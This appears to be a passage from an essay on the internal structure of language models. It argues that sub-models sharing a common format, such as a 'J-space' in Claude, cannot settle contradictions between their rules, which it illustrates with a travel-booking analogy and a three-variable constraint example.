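A network could also fall between a single model and a collection of isolated ones, with sub-models that exchange results in a common format but don't share most of their knowledge. The J-space in Claude is a candidate for such a format. Ruthenis's argument about interfaces supports this arrangement more directly than it supports a single world-model, since a channel between two systems is useful because they remain separate. Li and colleagues also think it plausible that many networks combine a world model with miscellaneous rules of thumb.

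Computer systems often work this way. An airline and a hotel may record dates in the same format, which lets a travel website copy an arrival date from one booking to the other. But the format does not stop a traveller from booking a room for the night before the flight lands. To prevent that, some program has to check the two bookings against a rule for how they should be related.

A common format would not resolve conflicts between sub-models. This could be a serious problem if Quanta Magazine was right in 2025 to describe language models as collections of disconnected rules, some of which may contradict one another.

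In the yes-or-no example, suppose all three sub-models can read and change *A*, *B* and *C*, and *A* starts as yes. One sub-model sets *B* to no, so that it differs from *A*. Another sets *C* to yes, so that it differs from *B*. The third detects that *A* and *C* match and changes *C* to no, but now *B* and *C* match, and each further correction breaks another requirement. A transformer runs through its layers only once for each token, so the last sub-model to make a change would determine the result. To do better, the network would have to represent the requirements themselves, detect that they cannot all hold, and select one to give up.

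A model might do some of this in writing as it works through a problem step by step. It can put two conflicting results into its text, where later steps can compare them. The text would then serve as the common format. The model could resolve the conflict for that answer without changing either of the sub-models that caused it, so the same conflict could return in the next conversation.
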